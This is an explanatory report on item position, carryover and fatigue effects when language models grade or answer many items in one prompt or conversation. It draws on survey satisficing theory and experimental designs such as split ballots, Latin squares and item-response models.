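# Item position and fatigue effects when language models answer or grade many items

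## Position, order and fatigue: the terms and the set-up

Here, an item is one question to answer or one piece of work to grade. An item position effect is a change in the answer or grade caused by where the item stands in a sequence. A fatigue effect is a fall in quality or effort caused by the amount of work already done. Survey researchers and test designers have long looked for both in people. The same effects are now worth looking for in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use these models to fill in questionnaires and to grade, label and moderate text, often many items at a time.

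A school science exercise asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and one student wrote: "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." A human grader marked the answer correct. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave it to Qwen3-4B, a small model whose trained parameters anyone can download, with three grades to choose from: incorrect, partial and correct. When the prompt held only this answer, the model graded it correct with a probability of 0.97. When the same answer was fourteenth among 25, the model graded it partial with a probability that rounds to 1.00. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction did not change the partial grade, but drawing a new random batch sometimes did. In a second batch, the answer was fifteenth and the model again graded it partial. In a third, it was eighth and the model graded it correct.

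The answer did well in the early slot and badly in the two later ones, but three verdicts cannot show whether fatigue was the cause, because the 24 other answers and their order also changed with each batch. Separating these effects requires some idea of how a model reaches a verdict.

### How a model gets to verdict twelve

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generation as a loop in which the program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text, including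 the model's own output, back in to get the next distribution. This is called left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation.

The context window is all the text that the model can draw on at one time, including the response in progress. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. Twenty-five one-sentence answers fill a few pages at most, so lack of room does not explain errors in them. Length can still do harm well below the limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. Length itself is therefore a rival explanation whenever a model does worse late in a long job.

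Now suppose that a prompt holds instructions and 25 answers and asks for 25 verdicts. The model writes them as one list, from first to last. When it comes to the twelfth, its context holds the instructions, all 25 answers and the eleven verdicts it has already written. In symbols, with $x$ for the texts of the $k$ items and $y_t$ for the verdict in slot $t$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

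where $y_{<t}$ stands for the verdicts before slot $t$. Each factor depends on every text in the prompt and on every earlier verdict. Xie and Alanwar call these two routes the text channel and the verdict channel, and nothing in an ordinary model of this type closes either of them.

The model gives its verdict on item 1 after the text of item 25, because the whole prompt comes before the list of verdicts. By contrast, a student taking an exam has usually not read the last question when answering the first.

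### Three ways to present many items

The simplest set-up gives each item a fresh context, meaning a new prompt or conversation that contains only the instructions and that item. A thousand items then require a thousand requests.

Nothing can build up across those requests unless the application adds stored memory or earlier chat to the prompt, in which case the context was never fresh. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes only the text in the context and leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, as they were. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise describes a service that is stateless by default. The model is therefore the same for the thousandth item as for the first, whereas a human marker is still affected by the earlier essays even with a clean score sheet for each one.

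Repeated runs may still differ slightly. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in a batch, numerical noise alone changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions. This noise makes measurement less precise, but there is no reason to expect it to grow with the number of items already graded.

In-context batching means putting several items in one prompt and requesting an answer or verdict for each. People do this to save money, since separate requests repeat the same instructions. In work on social-science annotation cited by Xie and Alanwar, Pipal and colleagues found that batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points for most current models. Batching assumes that the grader is *separable*, meaning that it gives an item the same verdict whatever the item's position and whatever else is in the prompt. Grading each item in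 a fresh context guarantees this, apart from noise, but batching does not, as the student's answer showed.

Grading a single piece of work can also involve a batch. A judge that checks one essay against eight criteria in a single prompt is handling eight items. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared this with checking each criterion separately. Batching made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to mark a criterion as satisfied, and the size of this effect varied with the criterion's position in the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

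The remaining arrangement is a running conversation, in which the model receives one item per turn and earlier questions and answers stay in the context. Temkit (2026) studied this arrangement in *AMEL* because production systems often put many items through one conversation to save money. Temkit presented each test item either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

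A model's only memory of a conversation is the transcript, which by default the developer's software resends in full with every new message. Some newer interfaces store the history on the provider's side, but OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input each time a developer chains replies this way. The model's verdict on item 12 can therefore depend on items 1 to 11 but, unlike in batching, not on item 13, which has not yet been sent.

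The transcript may also be inaccurate or incomplete. Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so an experimenter can give a model a history of ten rejections that it never issued. In Anthropic's chat products, software summarises early messages as a conversation nears the limit of the context window. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate working before its answer, may not have access to that working later. OpenAI offers a setting on some models that carries the working forward, but Anthropic describes a set-up that strips it from previous turns, so a long conversation may contain fifty answers without the working that produced them.

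### Judging formats

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or labels pieces of work. The required output format varies, and it determines where an ordering can arise.

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the pairwise format is closely studied but of limited use where there is no second response or where a finer scale matters. In listwise grading, the judge ranks several candidates at once. Sorting pointwise scores also produces a ranking, as does combining pairwise choices through votes or a tournament (*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, 2026). For this report, the advantage of sorting scores is that the judge can grade each candidate in a separate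 context.

A judge can also grade a text by choosing a level from a rubric, a written list of grades with a description of each. This resembles pointwise grading because the judge sees only one text. But Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that the levels form a list, so the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. They shuffled the levels and found position bias, a systematic preference for options in a certain position regardless of their content. Some judges favoured the level at the top of the list and others the one at the bottom. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

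The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading is separate from the choice of how to present the items. A judge can give pointwise scores in a fresh context for each item, in a batch or over a conversation. A pairwise comparison presents two texts together even in a fresh context.

### Four effects

**Option order** is the order of the answer choices within a single item. It affects the result if a model picks the right answer to a question when it is choice A but misses it when the same words are choice D. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that people show such effects too. Respondents tend to favour choices late in the list on the telephone and choices near the top when they fill in the form themselves. The two responses in a pairwise comparison and the levels of a rubric also count as options.

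**Item position** is the item's slot in the whole sequence. *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* defines a position effect as a difference in the distribution of an item's score that depends on where in the test the item appears. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports a case in which Albano found items in a first-grade reading test to be 8% harder in the middle of the test than at the beginning. The definition does not specify a cause. Fatigue could produce a position effect, but so could warming up or a habit of attending mainly to the start and end of a long text.

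**Carryover** is a change in the answer to one item caused by the content of earlier items or the answers given to them. In a 2003 Pew Research Center poll, 45% of respondents favoured legal agreements for same-sex couples when the question followed one about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% when it did not. Temkit's example for models is a code reviewer that has just rejected ten submissions and might give the eleventh a different verdict than it would have given it alone. In a batch, items further down the prompt can also influence an answer through the text channel, but this effect of neighbouring items is not carryover.

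Xie and Alanwar's notation separates an item's position from its neighbours. It describes the item's context by its slot, its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those other items. If the student's answer stays in slot 14 while the other 24 answers are replaced or reshuffled, the slot cannot explain a changed verdict.

**Fatigue**, the narrowest of the four terms, is a fall in quality or effort caused by the amount of work already done, with the item and the content before it held fixed. The standard example is a student who would work through a sum at the start of an exam but guesses at the same sum after a hundred others. Survey researchers often describe the result as satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer that takes less thought than the best one. Fatigue is harder to demonstrate than a position effect. Hamamoto Filho, Bremers and colleagues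 (2026), in *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students’ Performance*, had 3,985 medical students take the same 120 questions, one group from first to last and the other from last to first. Each group tended to do better than the other on the questions it saw early. However, the researchers did not measure tiredness or response times, and they acknowledge that motivation or test strategy may have played a part. Reversing the test also changes which questions come before each item, so carryover is another possible explanation.

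Fatigue is harder to define for a language model, because work already done can affect the next token only through the context. If two transcripts match token for token, the model computes the same probabilities, up to numerical noise, whether it wrote the earlier answers or a researcher typed them in. It therefore has no tiredness separate from the text, but it could still respond to how much completed work the text contains. Its fifty-first verdict might be hastier than its sixth, even if the earlier items were equally hard and had the same mix of answers. "Held fixed" then has to mean the same kind of content, since fifty answers cannot be the same text as five. A careful test would also need a comparison with equally long text that contains no answered items, because performance can decline as the context grows (context rot).

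| | Option order | Item position | Carryover | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context per item | Possible if the item has options or rubric levels | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| In-context batching | Possible, as above | Possible | Possible; later items can also act through their text | Possible in principle |
| Running conversation | Possible, as above | Possible | Possible, from earlier turns only | Possible in principle |

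A plain accuracy curve doesn't separate most of these effects. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions in one prompt and gets 90% of the first ten right and 80% of the last ten. The drop could come from fatigue, a run of "no" answers that influenced later ones, the length of the prompt, or harder questions at the end. A flat curve doesn't rule out these effects either. If neighbouring items push some verdicts up and others down, the average may hardly change while individual students get different grades. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report the flip rate, the share of items whose decision changes when only the order or the surrounding items change.

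## Satisficing theory and what it predicts for a language model

Survey researchers usually explain careless answers with satisficing theory, in which fatigue is one cause among several. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the "economic man" assumed by traditional economic theory, who knows his surroundings well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon thought that people usually look through the options until they find one that is good enough.

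Krosnick and Alwin applied the idea to surveys in *Satisficing* (1987). Respondents may have to report how often they saw a doctor last year, then give their opinions on one political controversy after another, and they get little in return. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many people lose interest early in an interview, so they predicted more satisficing towards the end. Krosnick developed the theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) and reviewed the evidence for it in *Survey Research* (1999).

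### Answering in four steps

The theory starts from an account of how people answer questions that several groups of psychologists had proposed, including Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Suppose a survey asks how important it is for a child to have good manners. The respondent first interprets the question, deciding what "good manners" covers, and then searches memory for relevant beliefs and experiences. The respondent combines these into a judgement and reports it by picking one of the available answers, such as "very important". Someone who does all of this thoroughly and without bias is optimizing.

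Krosnick distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but does each less carefully, perhaps recalling one relevant experience instead of several. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the memory search and the judgement, reads the question superficially, and chooses an answer that looks reasonable, based on some cue in the wording or on nothing. Both lie on a continuum that runs from optimizing to strong satisficing.

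Three conditions determine how likely satisficing is. Task difficulty covers hard wording and hard-to-recall facts, but also an interviewer who reads too fast or a distraction in the room. Ability includes general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on whether the respondent enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and believes the survey is useful, as well as on how the interviewer behaves. Fatigue belongs under motivation too. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give Krosnick's 1991 version as a ratio, where the $a$ terms are weights:

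$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

The formula can give results above 1, so it is better read as a claim about the direction of each factor's effect than as a real probability. Because the factors multiply, the ratio doubles if fatigue halves motivation. A question with a 5% chance of a satisficed answer goes to 10%, while a harder one at 20% goes to 40%. Fatigue should therefore increase satisficing most on hard questions and among less able respondents.

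The evidence for that interaction is thin. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015. Sixty-four looked at more than one of the three conditions, and half of those reported a significant interaction. Motivation on its own had a significant effect in 39 of the 57 articles that examined it, but researchers measured it in many ways. Only nine articles used interview length, the measure closest to fatigue.

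### The symptoms and the effort they save

Researchers look for signs of satisficing in the answers that a person saving effort would tend to give, because they can't see whether someone skipped a step. One such answer is the first acceptable option in a list, since choosing it spares the respondent from evaluating the rest.

Another form of satisficing is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. According to Krosnick, most people who consider a statement first look for reasons to accept it, and a tired person may stop before getting to the reasons against it, which would be weak satisficing. A strong satisficer can agree without considering the statement at all, because agreeing is polite and needs no defence.

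When a questionnaire asks people to rate a series of objects on the same scale, called a grid, they can save effort by giving every object the same rating. Krosnick and Alwin used a question from the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States that asked people to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, including honesty, self-control and being a good student. All 13 are desirable, so a respondent can call every one "extremely important" and avoid comparing them. Almost a tenth of respondents gave all 13 the same rating. Less educated people differentiated less between the qualities, as the theory predicts, but parents differentiated no more than non-parents, although the topic presumably mattered more to parents.

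Respondents can answer "don't know" to avoid forming an opinion, but it is also the right answer for someone who has none, so on its own it is weak evidence of satisficing. In his review, Krosnick puts more weight on studies in which "don't know" answers became more common late in a questionnaire, since respondents are no less knowledgeable by then. Other studies he reviews found more identical ratings near the end, and more acquiescence once people were tired.

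Some symptoms are more dependable than others. Roberts and colleagues counted the articles that reported effects for or against the theory. Most articles supported it on option order (22 for, 6 against) and "don't know" answers (24 for, 8 against). The split was closer to even on acquiescence (8 for, 6 against) and identical ratings (15 for, 12 against).

### Why readers favour the top and listeners the end

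Satisficing theory can explain why option order has opposite effects on paper and on the telephone. Someone reading a list starts at the top and looks for reasons to accept each option. Survey designers mostly offer reasonable options, so the reader usually finds a reason to accept the first one or two. By then the reader's mind is cluttered with thoughts about the early options, which Krosnick counts as a small fatigue effect within a single question. A weak satisficer skims the rest or stops, which produces primacy, a preference for early options.

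When an interviewer reads options aloud over the telephone, each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the one before. Only the last option is followed by a pause, and it is also the freshest in memory, so respondents mostly show recency, a preference for late options. In the studies Krosnick reviewed where the options did not form a scale, every order effect was primacy, a preference for early options, when the options were shown in writing, and nearly every one was recency when they were read aloud. Rating scales seem to be different. Two studies found primacy even when interviewers read the scale aloud, perhaps because people choose the first point they find acceptable.

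Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, found further support in 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Some questions opened with a sentence that sounded complete, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", before offering two options. Listeners could begin forming an answer before hearing either option, and recency effects were weaker than for questions worded so that listeners would wait for the list. But Holbrook and colleagues point out that these respondents may have satisficed just as much and simply focused their thinking elsewhere, so a smaller order effect doesn't necessarily mean more effort.

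### What carries over to a model

Task difficulty applies clearly to language models, since long, ambiguous or unusual items are harder for them too. Ability corresponds roughly to a model's size and training. Motivation is harder to apply, because the theory assumes that effort is a burden to the respondent.

A standard dense language model puts every token through the same layers and uses all its weights each time. If it answers each item with a single label and no written working, then at a given point in the text, writing "don't know" or repeating the last grade takes as much computation as writing the correct answer. These responses can save a person effort, but they don't save this model any computation, so they need another explanation when the model gives them.

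A model can do less work only by writing less, which means shortening the working before an answer, shortening the explanation after it, or leaving items out. Training that rewards short answers in effect penalises each token of working. That could make a model careless, but probably from the first item, whereas fatigue has to grow with the work done.

A token limit on the whole response could produce something closer to fatigue. Suppose a model has 5,000 tokens to grade 25 essays and uses 400 on each of the first ten. Only 1,000 tokens remain for the other fifteen, or about 67 each. Effort per item then falls because of the work already done, which meets the definition of fatigue used here, although the cause is the token limit and raising it should remove the effect. Models also learn from text written by people, some of whom write shorter comments as a long list goes on, and a model might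 imitate that pattern. Both explanations are conjectures, but without some such mechanism, satisficing theory gives no reason to expect fatigue in a model.

The explanation of primacy and recency doesn't fully apply to a model either. A model has the whole list of options in its context, as a reader has it on the page, so the last option doesn't displace the first from a short-term memory. But the model also processes the list in order, as a listener does. Li (2025) notes in *Old Experience Helps* that information from earlier options accumulates and affects how the model processes later ones. The theory therefore doesn't predict which end of the list a model should favour, and the rubric experiments by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found some judges that favoured the start and others that favoured the end. With fatigue, a model's existing preference for one end should become stronger.

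### Li's proposal and the problem of cause

Li goes further and proposes treating a model that labels texts as a survey respondent who may be satisficing. An inattentive respondent can still tick the right box, and a model can still produce the expert's label by relying on common patterns in its training instead of the text. Accuracy scores would not reveal either problem. Li therefore matches problems in surveys with problems in models and borrows a check from questionnaire design for each. Order effects correspond to a model's preference for certain letters or positions, and contradictory answers to a statement and its reverse correspond to contradictory answers to a prompt and its negation.

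The test used the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers that experts had labelled "New Finding", "Technical Advance" or "Interesting Hypothesis". Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters chose among the three labels. Li then changed which letter went with which label, moved the lettered options around the list, or asked what was *not* the paper's main contribution. Depending on the model and the change, about 5% to 25% of the answers flipped. The smallest model was the least stable, with flip rates from 10.5% to 25.4%. "Interesting Hypothesis", the rarest label, generally had the highest flip rates.

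These results fit the parts of the theory about ability and difficulty, but they can't test the part about fatigue. Li mentions respondents who tire near the end of a survey as a parallel, but each prompt held only one abstract, so no earlier items could have caused fatigue. Li also limited the answer to one token, so the model had no written reasoning to shorten.

There is also a simpler explanation for the flips. Li asked the models about each label separately, as a yes-or-no question, and rescaled the "yes" probabilities to sum to one. A reliability score then measured how far the result was from an even split:

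$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\left(\frac{p_i}{1/k}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of label $i$ and $k$ is the number of labels. With three labels, $R$ is 0 when all are equally likely and about 1.10 when the model is certain. For a paper on how Oregon ranked health services, the smallest model gave the labels probabilities of 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, so $R$ was 0.00. With probabilities that close, almost any edit to the prompt could change which label it chose. A person who had thought hard about the abstract and still couldn't decide might waver too. By Li's threshold, 45.8% of the smallest model's labels were unreliable, compared with 5.0% of the largest model's. Uncertainty can therefore explain much of the instability without assuming that the models save effort.

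So the same output doesn't establish the same cause, and research on people has this weakness too. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they had no clear-cut way to identify satisficing, and assumed that less varied ratings meant less effort. Roberts and colleagues found that very few studies tried to measure satisficing directly. When the expected symptoms failed to appear, researchers usually concluded that people were not satisficing in that setting, not that the theory was wrong. Acquiescence, for example, has other possible explanations. Psychologists have attributed it to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference towards interviewers of higher status. Krosnick prefers satisficing partly because acquiescence increases with difficult questions and fatigue, which the other explanations don't predict.

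The same argument can be applied to models. A model trained to be agreeable might say "yes" too often, but it would do so on item 1 as well as on item 50, so agreeableness alone would not explain a symptom that gets stronger as the model works through more items.

### Signatures of fatigue

Carryover can also get stronger over a long batch, so a test needs predictions that differ between carryover and fatigue. Five possible signs of fatigue are a decline after neutral items, an effect that grows with workload, less effort per item, a stronger option-order bias in late slots, and recovery after a reset, though the last three need some care to interpret.

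A model that put less effort into each item would show shorter working or fewer checks. But brevity may also come from carryover, where a model that sees twenty brief answers in its context copies their style in the twenty-first. An experimenter can guard against this by supplying earlier answers of constant length.

In human surveys, Holbrook and colleagues found that recency, the tendency to choose later options, grew by about 0.03 percentage points for each earlier question, with as many as 78 questions coming first. They found no significant relation among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions. If models behaved similarly, a batch of 20 items would be too short to show the effect. The study also compared different questions at different positions rather than moving the same question. One study of rating scales that Krosnick cites found no stronger order effects late in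 a questionnaire, so it isn't certain that order effects grow with position even in people.

Resetting the model by starting a fresh context removes fatigue, carryover and the effects of a long prompt together, so if its grading improves, we can't tell which of them was responsible. A more informative reset removes the earlier work but keeps what the model might have learned from it, for example by replacing twenty graded essays with a short note that eighteen of them failed. If the model still grades harshly, the pattern of earlier verdicts is a likely cause. If its grading recovers, fatigue becomes more plausible, provided that equally long text with no graded work doesn't cause the same decline.

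| Signature | Prediction if the model fatigues | Prediction from carryover alone | Other cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline after neutral items | The same item gets a worse answer in a later slot, even when earlier items are unrelated and their answers evenly mixed | Little or no decline, since earlier content does not favour any answer | Longer prompt |
| Growth with load | At the same slot, more demanding earlier work does more harm, especially to hard items | Harm depends on what earlier items and answers said, not on how much work they took | Longer or more confusing earlier text |
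| Less effort per item | Working gets shorter and checks get rarer as completed items accumulate | The answer may change, but effort need not fall | Copying of short earlier answers; a shared token limit |
| Stronger option-order bias late in the batch | Late answers depend more on where an option stands | Answers move towards a certain content or label, wherever it stands | Earlier answers that mostly used one letter or place |
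| Recovery after a reset | Quality returns once the completed work is gone, even if a summary of its content remains | The shift persists as long as the summary conveys the content behind it | Shorter prompt after the reset |

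## How randomised order and split-ballot designs isolate a position effect

When the hard questions in a test come last, accuracy falls towards the end even without a position effect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in one prompt, 50 easy ones and then 50 hard ones, and gets 90% of the first half right and 70% of the second. An experimenter then shuffles the questions afresh for each of many prompts, and the model averages 81% on the first half and 79% on the second. Each half now has the same mix of questions on average, so the remaining 2-point drop is the position effect, and the other 18 points of the original drop came from difficulty.

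| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 88% |
| Hard questions | 72% | 70% |
| Even mix | 81% | 79% |

In the fixed order, the experimenter sees only the 90% and the 70%. If the hard questions had come first, the same model would have scored 72% and then 88%, and it would have seemed to improve as the test went on.

Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, found this confound in Brazil's college admission exam, where students answer 90 multiple-choice questions on each of two days. Among about 15 million students, the share of correct answers fell by 21.4 percentage points over a day. To prevent cheating, the exam authority randomly hands out four booklets with the same questions in different orders within each subject. One science question was number 46 in one booklet, where 40.8% of students got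 it right, and number 87 in another, where 29.9% did. When Reyes compared each question only with itself across booklets, the decline was 7.2 points over a day, so about two-thirds of the raw fall came from differences between the questions.

The 7.2-point figure is partly an extrapolation. The subjects always come in the same order, so no question moves from the start of the day to the end, and Reyes reached the figure by scaling up a loss of about 0.08 points per position. Reyes attributes the loss to limited mental endurance but could not observe fatigue directly and used position as a proxy. The random booklets show that position matters, but not why.

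### The split ballot

Survey researchers deal with this kind of confound by giving random parts of a sample different versions of a question. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in what the researcher changed. CBS News describes a case from August 1998, when Gallup's figures suggested that the public had turned against President Clinton after his admission. Gallup had also changed how it introduced the question. The next day it asked a random half of its sample one version and the rest the other, and the original version showed no big change in opinion.

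The same method works for order. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin used it to test whether people reading a list favour the options at the top, as satisficing theory predicts. Interviewers for the 1984 General Social Survey showed respondents a card with 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were most desirable. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the usual order and 446 who saw it reversed.

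| Quality | Place in usual order | Place in reversed order | Chosen in usual order | Chosen in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Acts like a boy or like a girl | 7 | 7 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Qualities near the top did better, and the middle one, which stayed in seventh place, hardly changed. Good manners dropped from fifth to eleventh in the overall ranking. Order made almost no difference when respondents picked the three least important qualities, perhaps because they knew the list by then and had three fewer options to consider.

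Reversing the list changed both each quality's position and which qualities came before it. Good manners in last place comes after honesty and responsibility, so it may lose votes because it looks trivial beside them rather than because people skim the end of a list. Two orders can't separate those explanations. They also can't show how the effect varies along the whole list, since each quality appears in at most two places.

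Each person saw only one card, so the experiment couldn't show who would have answered differently with the other one. The 16-point gap for good manners is a net figure, so more than 16% of people might have answered differently. The question also has no correct answer, so neither percentage is obviously the true one. The experiment tested option order, not item position. Holbrook and colleagues had to pool hundreds of such experiments to find out whether order effects grow over a long interview.

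The assignment wasn't fully random either. Krosnick and Alwin found that people who saw the usual order were better educated than those who saw the reversed one, but thought this had probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. Smith and Peterson (1986), in *Problems in Form Randomization on the General Social Surveys*, found that the survey handed out its three forms in a repeating cycle that ran in step with the table used to choose which adult to interview in each household. As a result, in homes with three eligible adults, the oldest always got the first form and the youngest always got the third, which carried the reversed list.

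This affected about 10% of the sample in years with three forms. In years with two forms it affected about 60%, and husbands mostly got one form while their wives got the other. Smith and Peterson judged the distortions generally minor, but the General Social Survey's *Experimental Forms* still tells users to apply a correcting weight. An experiment on models could have the same problem. If a file lists an easy, a medium and a hard version of each question in turn, and a script assigns three orders in turn, order and difficulty will match exactly. Assigning the orders with a random number generator avoids this.

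### Shuffling, rotation and Latin squares

Full randomisation means drawing a new random order for every prompt. Twenty-five items have about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ possible orders, so an experimenter can only sample them. Over many prompts, though, each item appears both early and late and has many different neighbours, so item difficulty has no systematic link with position.

Shuffling averages over which items came before, but the number of earlier items still rises with the slot, so carryover from earlier grades remains. Suppose every failing grade in the context makes a model slightly stricter with the next essay, and 70% of the essays fail. In slot 2, the context holds one earlier verdict, which is a fail 70% of the time. In slot 25, it holds about 17 fails. Grades will drift downwards in nearly every random order, and the average curve will look like fatigue.

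Randomising the order doesn't correct individual answers. Krosnick and Alwin noted that shuffling the list of qualities for each respondent would turn the order effect into random error but leave each person's answer distorted. Whether averaging a model's verdicts over several orders can correct them is discussed with the other remedies.

In a small experiment, random ordering can put one item in late slots more often than another. Counterbalancing prevents this. The simplest version is rotation, in which the first item moves to the end for each new prompt until every item has been in every slot once. A batch of 25 items therefore needs only 25 orders. The REST benchmark, which puts several questions in one prompt, uses this kind of rotation.

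A rotation is one kind of Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* points out that the simple kind is weak because the same items keep following one another. In the rotation on the left below, B comes immediately after A in three of the four prompts and never immediately after C or D.

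| Prompt | Simple rotation | Balanced square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the balanced square, each item comes directly after every other item exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls such a design balanced for first-order carryover, meaning the effect of one item on the next. With four items, the square uses only 4 of the 24 possible orders. With an odd number of items, the generator needs twice as many orders as items, so a batch of 25 would take 50.

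First-order balance was designed for cases where a treatment affects only the one immediately after it. When a language model reaches the twentieth item, its context still contains all the earlier verdicts, so balancing which item comes immediately before deals with only part of the problem. The University of Southampton notes that a Latin square used once also can't test interactions, so the researcher has to assume they are negligible. According to satisficing theory, hard items should suffer more than easy ones in late positions. Testing for this interaction requires several squares built from different starting orders.

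A balanced design can still hide a lot, as an experiment with German vocational students shows. Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, used a pool of 339 questions in mathematics, science and reading, grouped by subject into three blocks per test. Each question appeared equally often in each position within its block, the three subjects came in all six possible orders, and students received their versions at random. Looking at position alone, they found the familiar pattern that science and reading questions were harder when they appeared later.

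The pattern changed when Rose and colleagues took the order of the subjects into account. Reading questions were 0.43 harder on the log-odds scale in the middle block than in the first block if mathematics had come first, but 0.30 easier if science had come first. The amount of earlier work was roughly the same in both cases, and position within a block had almost no effect. Rose and colleagues concluded that neither fatigue nor practice explains this well. They also rejected giving everybody the same order, because this leaves the effects in place and makes them impossible to measure. A model that grades essays after code, or code after essays, could show similar shifts.

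### Assigning the length at random

Another approach is to vary the length of the whole questionnaire or interview. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, describes an experiment with 8,000 residents of Gothenburg, half of whom were due to receive 149 questions and half 205. Roberts, Eva and colleagues randomly assigned people to telephone interviews of 30, 45 or 60 minutes and compared their answers to questions on happiness and wellbeing.

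Randomly assigned groups may stop being comparable if some people decline to take part after assignment. *Surely Shorter is Better?* cites an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak in which 75% of people started a web survey announced as 10 minutes long, but only 62% started one announced as 30 minutes. Those who accept a long survey may be more patient than average, which would make fatigue look smaller. Language models don't drop out before a long prompt begins, but they may skip items or stop before the end of the list. Leaving the missing verdicts out of the average would create a similar bias.

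When all the items are in one prompt, the size of the batch can affect even the early slots. By slot 5 the model has written four verdicts, whether the batch has 10 items or 50, so fatigue can't explain a difference in that slot between the two batches. The longer prompt can, and so can an instruction to grade 50 essays, which might lead the model to write less about each one from the start. If the items arrive one at a time in a conversation, the model hasn't yet received the later ones, so the results for slot 5 should be the same unless an instruction reveals the total. An experimenter can therefore compare the early slots across batch sizes before attributing a difference in the late slots to accumulated work.

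### A model with a slope for position

Comparing two halves throws away information about the slots within each half. An item-response model uses all of them. For item $i$ in slot $s$ of prompt $c$, it gives the probability $P$ of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b_i - \delta\,(s-1) + u_c.$$

$\theta$ is the language model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\delta$ is the loss per slot. Subtracting 1 from $s$ makes $\theta - b_i$ the log-odds of a correct answer in the first slot. The last term, $u_c$, is a shift shared by all the answers in one prompt, which allows for prompts that go unusually well or badly. Without the last two terms, this is the Rasch model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies the Rasch model to benchmark results, then extends it to cover language models that do better on certain items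 than their overall ability predicts.

The equation also shows why a fixed order cannot separate a position effect from item difficulty. If item $i$ is always in slot $s_i$, then for any number $c$, adding $c\,(s_i-1)$ to its difficulty and subtracting $c$ from $\delta$ leaves every predicted probability the same. A steep decline across equally hard items therefore fits the data just as well as no decline across items that get steadily harder. Moving the items between slots removes this ambiguity.

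In the invented example, the two halves of a 100-item prompt are 50 slots apart on average. For a typical item, a fall from 81% to 79% is 0.125 on the log-odds scale, so $\delta$ is about 0.0025 per slot, or about 0.25 from the first slot to the last. That shift would lower an item at 50% to about 44%, but an item at 95% only to about 94%. Hard items can therefore lose more percentage points than easy ones even when $\delta$ is the same for both. Anyone testing the prediction that fatigue harms hard items most has to say whether the harm is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

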